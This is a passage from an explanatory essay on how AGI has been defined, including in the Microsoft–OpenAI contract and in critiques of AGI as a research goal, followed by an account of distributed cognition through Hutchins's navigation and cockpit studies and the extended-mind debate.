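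Microsoft's rights under the contract depended on this phrase. Its licences covered only technology from before AGI, and the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent would decide when the company had reached AGI, VentureBeat reported. OpenAI explained the exclusion by its mission to make AGI benefit all of humanity. But the arrangement also let OpenAI end Microsoft's rights by interpreting a vague definition. According to The Information, Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

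By 2023 the companies had a more concrete test. The Information later reported, from documents OpenAI had given to investors, that an agreement that year recognised AGI only once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the report in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) and asks whether AGI had come to mean $100 billion in profit. The Decoder describes the profit condition as an addition to the work-based definition, not a replacement for it.

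Profits are much easier to check than "most economically valuable work". But they depend on a company's prices, customers and competitors as well as its technology. A firm could earn $100 billion from a very good but narrow product, such as a search engine. If several firms had an AGI, competition might leave none of them with large profits. The reported wording also refers to the *ability* to generate the money, so the companies could still have disagreed about a system that had not yet earned it. At the end of 2024 OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

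In October 2025 the companies agreed that OpenAI's board would no longer have the final say on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products, which were among the most valuable, would no longer depend on AGI. They would last through 2032 and include models built after AGI.

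The announcement did not say who would sit on the panel or what evidence they would need. Scientific American asked how such a group could decide when a machine had reached human-level intelligence. An independent panel would have removed the conflict of interest, but its experts would still have had to choose which year's wages to use and what "most" meant. The same agreement did contain a threshold that engineers could check. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before any declaration, its models would be subject to limits based on the amount of computation.

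The heads of both companies had meanwhile expressed doubts about the term. In February 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said it would be "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for the companies to claim an AGI milestone for themselves. That August Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" (The Decoder). In February 2026 the companies nevertheless confirmed in a joint statement that the contractual definition and the process for applying it were unchanged (Microsoft).

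Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the remaining conditions with fixed terms. Under the amended agreement that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, its licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The term AGI does not appear in the announcement. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applied. Brockman later supported this reading at Astra's launch, where, according to Huxiu, he said that the term was no longer tied to the agreement with Microsoft.

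The companies said they made the change for predictability and flexibility, and they also had commercial motives unrelated to defining AGI. OpenAI, for example, gained the right to sell all its products through any cloud provider. But to make the terms predictable, they chose two dates and a cap on payments, which both sides can check without an expert panel.

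## The case against AGI as a goal, and the replies

Microsoft and OpenAI did without the concept of AGI in their contract, and some researchers think, for several separate reasons, that the whole field should stop treating it as a goal.

### Values presented as technical choices

Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates something. For example, a doctor who calls a patient "healthy" describes the patient's body and also judges its condition to be good. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that "intelligent" is also a thick concept. Anyone who defines AGI has to decide which abilities are worth having, and people with different values will decide differently.

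Some of these decisions are easy to miss. Morris and colleagues left physical tasks out of their levels of AGI, although a tester can check whether a machine has made coffee as easily as check an essay. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote in 2023 that language models already had the most important parts of AGI, but admitted that the models were bad at arithmetic and at keeping to the facts. So they ranked arithmetic below translation and writing code, without giving a reason. Marcus thinks arithmetic and logic are indispensable.

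Legg and Hutter, like much of the field, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, whatever those goals are. By this definition, a machine that set out to fill the world with paperclips could be extremely intelligent. Someone who thinks intelligence includes judging which goals are worth pursuing would want a machine that could object to its instructions, and would presumably design it differently.

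Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart accept that a definition can contain values, but they object when authors present a choice of values as a technical matter. Their argument therefore doesn't rule out AGI as an engineering target. A speed limit reflects a judgement about how many deaths are worth how much time, and police can still measure whether a car has exceeded it. But the argument does show that AI experts have no special authority to choose the tasks that define AGI, just as engine experts have none to set the speed limit.

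The word "unsocial" in their title refers to another objection. Psychologists and AI testers usually test one person or one model working alone, which assumes that intelligence belongs to individuals and can be measured in isolation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejects the first assumption. He compares machines with the combined intellectual ability of humanity, including its firms and academic communities, which no single person could match.

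Testers could drop the second assumption more easily, by having the machine work with people during the test. Burnell and colleagues partly address this by including social cognition in their list of faculties, but a group can do badly even when each member has good social skills. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart suggest that AI systems cause unexpected harm after release partly because developers tested them in isolation. This is plausible, but they don't compare these systems with ones tested among people.

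### Giving up a single goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that AGI is a bad choice for the one distant aim that orients the whole field, because it makes existing problems in research worse. They say that people who use the term assume they have the same aim, and put off deciding what a system is for, expecting a general system to be useful for something. They call this delay "generality debt", after technical debt, the extra work programmers create for later by taking shortcuts. They also list eight things researchers have meant by generality, such as handling many kinds of task, being trainable for any task, and doing well on data that was not in the training set. A system advertised for every environment has no normal operating conditions to test it under.

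Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues also argue from the history of the field that researchers who commit to one approach can take a long time to notice that it is the wrong one. Researchers neglected deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, for decades, while companies invested heavily in expert systems, which follow hand-written rules. The group would therefore spread computing resources over many specific goals and let users and experts from other disciplines help choose them.

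One could also keep AGI as a goal and define it better. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out, but they reply that people often want this goal because they want a single vision for the field, which conflicts with pursuing many goals. They add that the words "general" and "intelligence" will attract hype under any definition.

The first reply counts against making AGI the only goal, but one laboratory could still work towards a carefully defined version while others work on something else. The second concerns the name, so a less exciting name might solve the problem. The critics suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings" for anyone who still wants a unifying goal, but this is vaguer than the definition in OpenAI's charter. They point out, correctly, that researchers have well-established ways to check whether a technology meets people's needs. But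 researchers first have to specify the technology, the people and the needs, and a claim of AGI requires the same kind of work.

### Humans as specialists

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, object to using human ability as the standard for general intelligence. They argue that evolution fitted people for a narrow range of tasks that mattered for survival, and that people think of themselves as general because they can't perceive what they can't do. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, loses to programs that are not especially difficult to write, and he seems good at chess because people compare him with other people.

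Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that the brain, like a computer, is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The two sides make different assumptions about resources, and assuming limited resources is more relevant to engineering. An ordinary laptop with unlimited time and memory could also carry out any computation, so generality in Hassabis's sense is not much of an achievement.

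Goldfeder and colleagues also reject most existing definitions of AGI as inconsistent, infeasible or impossible to assess. They call the definitions of Chollet and of Hendrycks and colleagues inconsistent because both use "general" for something that covers only the human range. This objection is mainly to the name, since Hendrycks and colleagues could remove the inconsistency by calling their target "human-range ability", without changing any of their tests.

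Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that names matter when they describe the aim of a whole field. Researchers who believe that humans are general may try to copy them and overlook useful tasks that people can't do. AlphaFold supports this point, because its predictions of protein shapes are valuable and a developer working through a list of human abilities would not have built it.

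The charge of infeasibility is weaker. Goldfeder and colleagues make it against Legg and Hutter because no system with finite resources can do well in every computable environment. But Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, sets no passing score, and a system can score higher on it without doing well everywhere. Goldfeder and colleagues also make the charge against Morris and colleagues, whose level 2 requires a system only to match the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks. People already do all of those tasks between them with finite resources, so finite resources can't be what makes level 2 impossible.

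In place of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that people do and can also do useful things that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. This resembles Chollet's proposal and has the same problem, because somebody must choose the tasks. Limiting them to important tasks doesn't settle the choice, since the software company and the family disagreed about which tasks are important.

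The critics' better argument for specialisation is that, when energy and computation are limited, a system that concentrates on a few tasks should outperform one that spreads itself over many. This holds when the tasks compete for the same resources. But if practice on one task also improves performance on others, a general system may do better, and only experiments can show which case applies.

### Standards that most people would fail

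Other critics think that definitions of AGI are too demanding. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the requirement that a machine be able to do anything a human can do on a computer. Because some humans are geniuses, the machine would have to match a genius in every field, which no actual person could do. Majumdar makes a related complaint in *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), where he calls human-level intelligence a "sociological comparison" because people differ so much in ability, schooling and access to tools.

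The essay divides AGI into stages. "Baby AGI" solves unfamiliar problems at a level within the human range, even if below average, and the author thinks it already exists. "Weak AGI" reasons as well as an average person but may lack abilities such as long-term memory. "Strong AGI" can do everything an average person can do on a computer.

One commenter answered that a definition is bad if it *includes* most humans, because the interesting things humanity does depend on abilities that most people lack. The commenter added that people have read for years that AGI could kill everyone, so they will think of a machine capable of that when they hear the term. Another suggested comparing the machine with the median person after a month's training in each task. This is useful because it specifies both a baseline and an amount of practice.

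Whether it matters that most people would fail depends on what the definition is for. Humans are the standard example of general intelligence, so a definition of general intelligence that excludes nearly all of them is flawed. But an engineering target can reasonably exceed what most people can do, just as a crane can be designed to lift loads that most people couldn't.

In a *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that AI has already met a reasonable standard. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence. The first consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries,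 which few people ever make. Chen and colleagues judge that the leading language models have reached the first two tiers, and that AGI doesn't require more than human ability.

They defend this as the way people judge one another. In the excerpts in *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), they also criticise sceptics who always predict failure just beyond the latest success, calling this "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

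Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that claims that AGI has arrived confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with real-world flexibility. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, published by Tech Policy Press, adds that the industry has turned an old philosophical question into a design goal. Fluent language was once a sign of thought, but companies now build systems to produce it.

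The critics have a good case here, because a machine can have some of the abilities that go together in people and lack others, as GPT-5's uneven scores showed. A tester who wants to hold a machine to the same standard as an olympiad winner has to check for abilities we can assume the winner has, such as remembering yesterday's conversation. But Chen and colleagues can fairly ask the critics to list those abilities before the next model appears, as Marcus and Brundage did with their ten tasks.

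If Chen and colleagues are right that AGI, as they define it, already exists, it can no longer serve as a goal.

### Essentially contested concepts

Two people can agree on every fact about a country's elections, courts and newspapers and still disagree about whether it is a democracy, because the word also expresses approval. The philosopher W. B. Gallie called such concepts "essentially contested", meaning that competent speakers keep disagreeing about how to apply them and evidence cannot settle the dispute.

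Aguilera Briones argues that AGI has several of the features Gallie described. The term expresses approval, has many components, and can be revised as new cases appear, and the rival parties know that others use it differently. Gallie also required the parties to accept a common exemplar, or standard case, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets this condition. Human beings are the obvious candidate. Hendrycks and colleagues base their definition on humans, and Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence, but Goldfeder and colleagues deny that they do.

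Aguilera Briones predicts from this partial fit that better models won't by themselves settle what AGI is. The 2023 debate over GPT-4 supports the prediction. When a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early version of the model, critics largely agreed about what it could do but disputed whether that was general intelligence.

Evidence can still narrow the dispute. Current models qualify as AGI under some definitions but not others, largely because their abilities are so uneven. If a machine met every definition, people would have much less to disagree about.

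People can also agree on a precise version of a contested concept for a particular purpose. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues note that researchers have several incompatible mathematical definitions of fairness. A bank's auditor could check a lending program against any one of them. Aguilera Briones asks what purpose a definition of AGI has to serve. A contract needs a definition that independent experts would apply in the same way. A forecaster needs one that follows a measurable trend, and a regulator who wants to take precautions early can accept false alarms that would be unacceptable in a contract.

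On this view, people who complain that a definition sets the bar too high are arguing for a different definition. Aguilera Briones considers that legitimate if they argue openly and disclose what they stand to gain. The same preprint proposes recording who wrote a definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it and who may revise it. OpenAI's original agreement with Microsoft would look bad in such a record, however clear its wording, because the board of OpenAI's own parent organisation decided when AGI had arrived. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) likewise treats AGI as a contested area of research rather than a milestone that a winning company can declare.

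### A destination with vague borders

A vague goal can still be useful to people who are far from it, though the vagueness matters more when they arrive. *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near*, a post on LessWrong, compares AGI to a holiday in New York. Travellers who live far away can agree to buy plane tickets before deciding whether they mean the city or the state. Once they are in Times Square, "Let's go to New York!" no longer helps them, and they have to choose a theatre and a show. The post concludes that AGI must be close, because people disagree so widely about whether it has arrived.

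A commenter replied that, by this reasoning, disagreement about what the Second Coming will look like would mean that it has arrived. The objection is good because disagreement would be evidence that AGI had arrived if people had agreed earlier, and they hadn't. Aguilera Briones cites a survey from about twenty years ago that had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks the term AGI was once useful but no longer is. She calls it a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. A term that vague was good enough in the early 2000s, when AI systems were still narrow. Today's systems have uneven abilities, so they satisfy some people's definitions and fall far short of others'. Machines might have met every definition at about the same time if they had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then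 a human.

Toner recommends naming the specific event expected to change the world. Her examples include the full automation of AI research, AI as adaptable as people, and AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips. These aren't complete tests either, since someone would still have to define full automation, but each points to a particular consequence and a reason to care about it.

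The New York comparison also makes early AGI research look easier than it was. Everyone going to New York can take the same plane, but different definitions of AGI require different research from the start. A developer who followed Chollet would work on learning from few examples, while one who followed OpenAI's charter would work on whatever improved performance in paid jobs. The term did at first steer researchers away from narrow programs, but Toner points out that ChatGPT was already clearly general in some sense in 2022.

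### The definitions as engineering targets

A goal that guides research must let a developer judge which of two changes to a system is progress, while a pass mark must let an outsider judge whether the system has reached the target. A goal can meet the first requirement without meeting the second, just as the instruction "go uphill" is enough to guide a climber but not to determine who has reached 4,000 metres.

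The table assesses each definition as a direction and as a pass mark. A developer who needs a direction will care most about whether the definition divides into parts, while an outsider who needs a pass mark will care about whether it can be verified and whether it sets a stopping point. The last column gives the behaviour that each definition rewards when developers try hard to meet it.

| Definition | Can a third party verify it? | Does it divide into parts? | Is there a stopping point? | What optimising for it rewards |
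|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Yes | Hardly, because the judge gives one overall verdict | Yes, with a fixed duration and success rate | Imitating people, including their mistakes |
| Legg and Hutter's Υ | Only in approximations | Yes, by environment | No | Skill in environments with short descriptions |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | The puzzles yes, the formula no | Yes, by task | Not in the formula | Training on similar puzzles |
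| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains | Mostly, though some parts need a grader's judgement | Yes, with a score for each domain | Yes, at 100% | Collecting the easiest points first |
| Morris and colleagues' level 2 | Not until someone lists the tasks | Yes, by task | Only roughly, at "most" tasks | Choosing favourable tasks |
| Burnell and colleagues' profile | Once the missing tests exist | Yes, by faculty | Only with an added rule | Neglecting abilities outside the ten faculties |
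| OpenAI's charter | Not until someone fixes the jobs, the year and "most" | Yes, by occupation | Only roughly | Neglecting unpaid and badly paid work |
| Every task better and more cheaply than workers | One failure refutes it, but confirming it is very hard | Yes, by task | Yes | Replacing workers instead of helping them |
| $100 billion in profits | Yes, once a company has earned them | By product, but not by ability | Yes | Selling whatever makes money |
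| Goldfeder and colleagues' adaptable intelligence | Not until someone says what is important | Yes, by task | No | Choosing tasks that machines learn quickly |

The profit condition is among the easiest to verify and has the least to do with intelligence. Of the definitions based on broad ability, that of Hendrycks and colleagues comes closest to serving in both roles. A zero for memory storage tells a developer what to work on, whatever one thinks of the total, and 100% is a definite endpoint. Aguilera Briones used five different criteria, including generality and the precision of the human baseline, and gave top marks on three of them both to this approach and to Chollet's, more than to any other. (Aguilera Briones deliberately doesn't add up the marks.)

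Optimisation is a problem for every definition in the table. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart cite social scientists' finding that common standards, such as university rankings, gradually change the institutions they measure. In the same way, training a model for a test makes its score weaker evidence of its ability. *AGI Considered Harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that developers can and do optimise directly for any clear set of examples, such as the ARC puzzles. For similar reasons, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues doubt that ARC's benefits outweigh the race for top scores it encourages.

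ARC's designers have responded by replacing the puzzles. They built ARC-AGI-2 after systems had beaten the first version with large amounts of computation. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved only 24% of ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 followed in 2026. Aguilera Briones notes that scores on the first two versions are not directly comparable. Replacing the puzzles keeps them useful for guiding research, but it means they cannot serve as a fixed pass mark.

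Chollet has also suggested when the series could end. He says AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create benchmarks that are easy for humans and impossible for AI. A critic could refute a claim to have reached this point by producing one such benchmark. Confirming the claim is much harder, because a benchmark could exist that nobody has thought of yet. The parties to a contract would do better to name one version of the test and a score, and accept that developers will train for it.

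## Distributed cognition: people and tools as one thinking system

Most of these definitions compare one machine with one person. Researchers who study distributed cognition instead treat a group of people and its equipment as the unit of analysis. Their best-known case is the naval navigation team that Edwin Hutchins studied.

Hutchins came to the subject by accident. In November 1980 he was on a US Navy ship to study the sailors who ran its steam plant. After most of a week below the waterline, he went up to the navigation bridge for fresh air, and the navigators' work caught his attention. When he began a proper study in 1984, he still expected to learn how individuals think on the job. He recalls in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) that he didn't see how much it mattered that the team shared the thinking until after his first period at sea.

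### One position fix

Hutchins calls his ship the *Palau*, a pseudonym. Near land, a team of up to ten people fixed its position, usually every three minutes. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, discussed the book alongside the sociologist Bruno Latour, and Bazerman's review describes the steps in fixing the ship's position. The table follows one bearing to a lighthouse through these steps, using an invented value of 30 degrees clockwise from north.

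| Who | What they do | Where the bearing is now |
|---|---|---|
| Sailor on one side of the ship | Lines up a sighting device with the lighthouse and reads the compass scale | In the sailor's head |
| The same sailor | Reports "zero three zero" over the intercom | In spoken words |
| Recorder on the bridge | Writes the number in a log and repeats it aloud | In ink, and in spoken words again |
| Plotter | Sets the arm of a protractor-like tool to 30 degrees and draws a line through the lighthouse on the chart | In the angle of a pencil line |

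A line from one landmark shows only that the ship is somewhere along it, so the team needs a second landmark. If nobody made an error, the line from a third landmark would pass through the point where the first two lines cross. In practice the three lines form a small triangle, and the team takes the ship to be inside it. An error of one degree in the bearing of a landmark two nautical miles away shifts its line by only about 70 yards, so the plotter can tell from a large triangle that something is wrong. Another sailor measures the depth of the water at the same moment as a further check.

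Hutchins calls this process a computation. The bearing passes from one medium to the next and changes form until someone can read the answer off the chart. The last change, into a pencil line on the chart, saves the most work. In algebra, each bearing θ gives an equation, x₁ − x = (y₁ − y) tan θ, where (x₁, y₁) is the landmark's position and (x, y) is the ship's. Two bearings give two equations to solve for x and y. The plotter solves them by looking at where two pencil lines cross.

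Each sailor's task is much narrower than navigation. The sailor at the sighting device has to recognise a lighthouse and read a number at the right moment, and the plotter never needs to see the lighthouse. The senior members understand the whole procedure and can catch the juniors' mistakes. But even they work mainly from the chart and the log, and nobody follows everything at once.

### The three-minute rule

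Navigators also use a shortcut to find the ship's speed. If the plotter has marked two fixes three minutes apart, the navigator sets a pair of dividers to the distance between them, moves the dividers to the chart's printed scale of yards, and reads 1,500. Dropping the two zeros gives the speed, 15 knots (nautical miles per hour).

Hutchins (2007) explains in *Enaction, imagination, and insight* that the rule works because three minutes is a twentieth of an hour and 100 yards is almost exactly a twentieth of a nautical mile. The number of hundreds of yards a ship covers in three minutes is therefore its speed in knots. The rule treats a nautical mile as 2,000 yards, but it is about 2,025, so the ship's true speed is 14.8 knots. This error is harmless because a fix that is off by 70 yards would affect the result much more. Hutchins adds that virtually all ship navigators can use the rule but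 few know why it works.

Without the rule, a navigator would have to convert 1,500 yards into 0.741 nautical miles and three minutes into 0.05 hours, then divide the distance by the time. UC San Diego's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 3*, a course guide to the book, stresses that people can do this calculation in many ways, each using a different mix of mental and physical resources. Long division requires arithmetic and a good memory for the steps, while using the dividers requires a steady hand and the ability to read a scale.

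Hutchins concludes that tools like these do not amplify anyone's abilities. The dividers make the navigator no better at division, but they remove the need for it. Similarly, he argues that writing something down does not strengthen the writer's memory, because reading a note is a different skill from recalling its contents.

*Nautical Slide Rule* (2009), by a ship's captain who blogs as Kennebec Captain, quotes Hutchins's view that what a person can do with a tool depends mainly on how the tool uses the person's abilities, and much less on how much information the tool processes. The captain found that this fitted his own experience with another simple instrument. Hutchins limits the claim to simple technology. It would be false of a satellite receiver, which does nearly all the calculation itself.

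### How a cockpit remembers

Hutchins applied the same approach to memory in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, also from 1995. An airliner's wings suit fast flight and can't hold the aircraft up at landing speed, so as the pilots slow down, they extend slats at the front and flaps at the back to enlarge the wings. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, below which the aircraft is too close to a stall, a sudden loss of lift that is very dangerous near the ground. Extending everything early would put heavy loads on the slats and flaps, so the pilots must make each change at about the right speed.

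Those speeds depend on the aircraft's weight. For a McDonnell Douglas MD-80 weighing 122,000 pounds, the minimum speed is 227 knots with the slats and flaps retracted, 177 with the slats out, and 152 with the slats out and the flaps at 15 degrees. The landing speed with the flaps at 40 degrees is 128 knots.

About half an hour before landing, when the crew has little else to do, the pilot who is not flying reads the plane's weight from a gauge and finds the card for that weight in a booklet. That pilot props up the card where both can see it and reads out the speeds. Each pilot then slides small markers called speed bugs to those speeds on the rim of an airspeed dial. Later, when both are busy, the pilot flying calls for the next setting as the needle approaches a bug, so neither has to remember a speed such as 177 or even read it off the dial.

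The booklet stores speeds for the life of the aircraft, the bugs store them for one landing, and the spoken numbers last only a moment. The pilots can check the two dials against each other and against the card. Hutchins objects to the usual description of a speed bug as a memory aid for the pilot, because the bug does nothing to the pilot's memory. In his words, the bugs are "part of the process by which the cockpit system remembers speeds". On this view, comparing a speed bug's memory with a pilot's would miss why the bug is useful.

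Pilots also found a use for one bug that its designers had not planned. On the final approach, an orange bug marks the target speed, and the pilot who is not flying must speak up if the aircraft is more than five knots off. The base of the bug covers about ten knots on the dial, so the pilot can tell without subtracting that the speed is within the limit if the needle points to any part of the base. An engineer told Hutchins that the specifications for the instrument on one Boeing model did not state how wide the base should be.

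Habits like this are easy to destroy by accident. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000), in *Distributed Cognition*, report that when manufacturers replaced the round dial with a digital "airspeed tape", they unintentionally removed features that pilots had been using. Boeing later gave the 737-700 a digital picture of the old dial. Testing whether the tape displayed the correct speed would not have revealed the problem, which was in how pilots used the display.

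Hutchins observed more than 100 flights from the cockpit, and airlines or regulators require nearly all of the practices he describes. But his account is a deliberately simplified description of the procedure rather than an experiment, and he says he cannot tell how well the pilots also remembered the speeds. He shows how a crew can land safely without anyone having to remember the speeds, but he does not measure how much safer the speed bugs make a landing.

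### What a group can do that its members cannot

Hutchins's central claim is that groups have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from the properties of their members alone. In an invented example, five lookouts each have a 70% chance of judging correctly whether a distant light is a buoy or a boat. If they judge independently and take a majority vote, the group is right about 84% of the time. If four of them agree with whoever speaks first, it is right 70% of the time. Anyone who knew both the lookouts' accuracy and the procedure could predict these figures, but testing the lookouts one by one would not reveal the difference.

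Groups can also do worse when their members talk more. Hutchins simulated communities of simple neural networks that had to interpret ambiguous evidence. When the networks influenced one another strongly from the start, they quickly converged on one interpretation and kept it even when the evidence went against it.

Hutchins was observing the team when the *Palau* lost steam power and its gyrocompass failed. The sailors at the sighting devices could then measure angles only from the ship's bow. To turn each angle into a true bearing, the team had to add the heading shown by a magnetic compass and two corrections for that compass's errors. This took three additions for each landmark, or nine for a three-landmark fix. If someone first adds the heading and the two corrections together, a fix takes only five additions, two for that sum and one for each landmark. After a period of confusion the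 team settled into this arrangement, and Hutchins argues that they did so before any of them had thought the procedure out.

The breakdown is better evidence for Hutchins's claim than the normal routine. On an ordinary day, one could credit the organisation of the work to whoever wrote the Navy's manuals, but no manual told the team to divide the sums this way. It is still a single incident, and Hutchins had to infer from recordings what each sailor understood.

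Hutchins also used his claim to criticize the cognitive science of his day, which described the mind as a computer that manipulates symbols. Turing based his original model of computation on a person working with pencil and paper. Hutchins thinks researchers took what the person and the paper could do together and attributed it to the person's brain. If he is right, programs that reasoned by explicit rules were models of people using written symbols, and a poor guide to what happens in a person's head. The criticism applies less to neural networks, which he used in his simulation.

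### Engelbart's trained human

The engineer Douglas Engelbart, who went on to invent the computer mouse, had proposed a similar unit three decades earlier. He wanted to make people better at solving complex problems. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force's research office, Engelbart (1962) called the unit H-LAM/T, for a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology in which he is Trained. Artefacts are physical objects, including those for handling symbols. Engelbart used "language" to mean the concepts into which a person divides the world and the symbols for those concepts. Methodology covers the person's methods and procedures.

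Engelbart distinguished what a person does alone, what an artefact does alone, and composite processes that involve both. When someone types a memo, the person chooses the words, the typewriter prints the letters, and only the two together produce the memo. He therefore concluded that it is the whole system, which he called H-LAM/T, "that has the capability" (Engelbart).

To show how much a tool matters, Douglas Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. *Augmenting Human Intellect* describes this as a way to "de-augment" a person. If every pencil had been that heavy, people would have made fewer notes and drafts and worked out more in their heads. Engelbart also imagined a machine that could quickly copy passages from old drafts into new ones. Its user could write down thoughts in any order and rearrange them later, so the machine would change how people composed as well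 as how fast they wrote.

Engelbart's unit is built around one person, whereas Hutchins's team has no single person at its centre. Engelbart also had a practical goal that he could pursue without defining intelligence. He could give people a new tool, train them in a method that suited it, and see whether they solved problems they could not solve before.

### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the bolder claim that an object outside the body can be part of a person's mind. In their best-known example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and sets off. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and sets off too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum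 was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because his notebook plays the same role for him as memory does for Inga.

Clark and Chalmers's "The Extended Mind" relies on what philosophers now call the parity principle, which holds that when something outside the head does a job that people would readily count as thinking if it happened inside, it is part of the person's thinking. Clark and Chalmers don't apply this to every object that someone consults. Otto, the man with Alzheimer's disease in their example, always has his notebook with him, can easily find what he needs in it, and trusts it without checking. They suggest more tentatively that it also matters that he endorsed each entry when he wrote it. A library book that he opened once would fail most of these conditions.

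Clark and Chalmers stress that Otto's notebook does the same job as memory, while Hutchins, who studies a crew rather than one person, is interested in how tools differ from the mental processes they replace. A speed bug is useful because, unlike a pilot's memory, it doesn't fade or suffer from distraction, and because pilots can glance at it instead of recalling the speed. The bug would probably fail the test that Otto's notebook passes, because pilots leave it in the cockpit and reset it for every landing, but it can still be part of the cockpit's memory. Hutchins can describe how the cockpit stores a speed without deciding what either pilot believes.

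### Whether the tools are part of the thinking

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied to Clark and Chalmers in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) and later work. They accept that people depend on tools, but they deny that interacting with a tool makes it part of the mind. They joked that, on Clark's view, a pencil could think that two plus two is four because it was coupled to a mathematician.

Clark replied that nobody claims the pencil or the notebook has thoughts of its own. A single neuron doesn't think either, but it is part of a system that does. The role something plays in the system is what matters, and Clark and Chalmers had given conditions for that. This answers the joke but leaves open which roles count.

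Adams and Aizawa reply that the ink in Otto's notebook refers to 53rd Street only because people agreed on what such marks mean, while thoughts have meaning without any such agreement. They also point out that human memory has peculiarities that a notebook lacks. For example, people recall the first and last items on a list better than those in the middle. They conclude that remembering and consulting a notebook are different kinds of process, which a science of memory should not group together.

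Defenders of the extended mind reply that this ties memory too closely to the human version. People would still say that an alien remembered a list even if it recalled every item equally well. Both sides have a point, because they are trying to explain different things. A psychologist looking for laws of human recall has good reason to leave notebooks out, but someone who wants to know how Otto reached the museum has to include his notebook.

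Hutchins answers the objection by defining cognition so that it applies equally to events inside a person and to people's dealings with objects and each other. He says the cockpit has a memory because the crew creates and saves a record in it, then uses that record later to organise their work. By that standard, a kitchen with a shopping list on the fridge also has a memory. Adams and Aizawa could accept all his observations and still insist that only the pilots remember anything in the ordinary sense. They would lose very little of practical value, because the lesson about the airspeed tape holds whether one calls the dial part of the crew's thinking or a tool the crew thinks with.

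### Computing without knowing

Ronald Giere, a philosopher of science, accepted distributed cognition but thought its supporters should not treat a system of people and tools as a mind. In papers from the 2000s he argued that such a system can produce knowledge without knowing anything. For example, the Hubble Space Telescope, its ground stations, software and astronomers together produce a picture of a distant galaxy. Giere held that only the astronomers know what the picture shows, because only people have beliefs, are conscious and can be responsible for what they do.

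The distinction fits the *Palau* well. The team and its instruments compute the ship's position, and the navigator who looks at the chart knows where the ship is. Responsibility also falls on people rather than instruments, so the Navy could discipline an officer if the ship ran aground.

Giere's view is harder to apply when no one person can hold all the relevant knowledge. Hundreds of physicists may sign a paper, although none of them could personally vouch for every detector, program and calculation behind it. Giere suggested saying that an experiment has established a result, without naming a knower. Some philosophers prefer to ascribe knowledge to the group, and courts already hold companies responsible for harm that no single employee chose to cause. But a court that fines a company relies on people inside it to understand the judgment and change what the company does. The example therefore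 supports holding organised groups of people responsible, but gives no reason to hold their equipment responsible too.

Hutchins can accept most of this, since his argument requires only that the system computes. He also writes that it contains people "who cannot be described entirely in computational terms", because rank and relationships affect who speaks to whom. Latour thinks Hutchins should have been more radical. He reads the book as leaving nothing of psychology, and argues that the idea of an individual mind survives mainly because modern societies want someone to hold responsible. That desire may explain part of the idea's appeal, but Hutchins's account still needs individuals who can recognise a lighthouse, remember a number and notice an error.

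### Where the system ends

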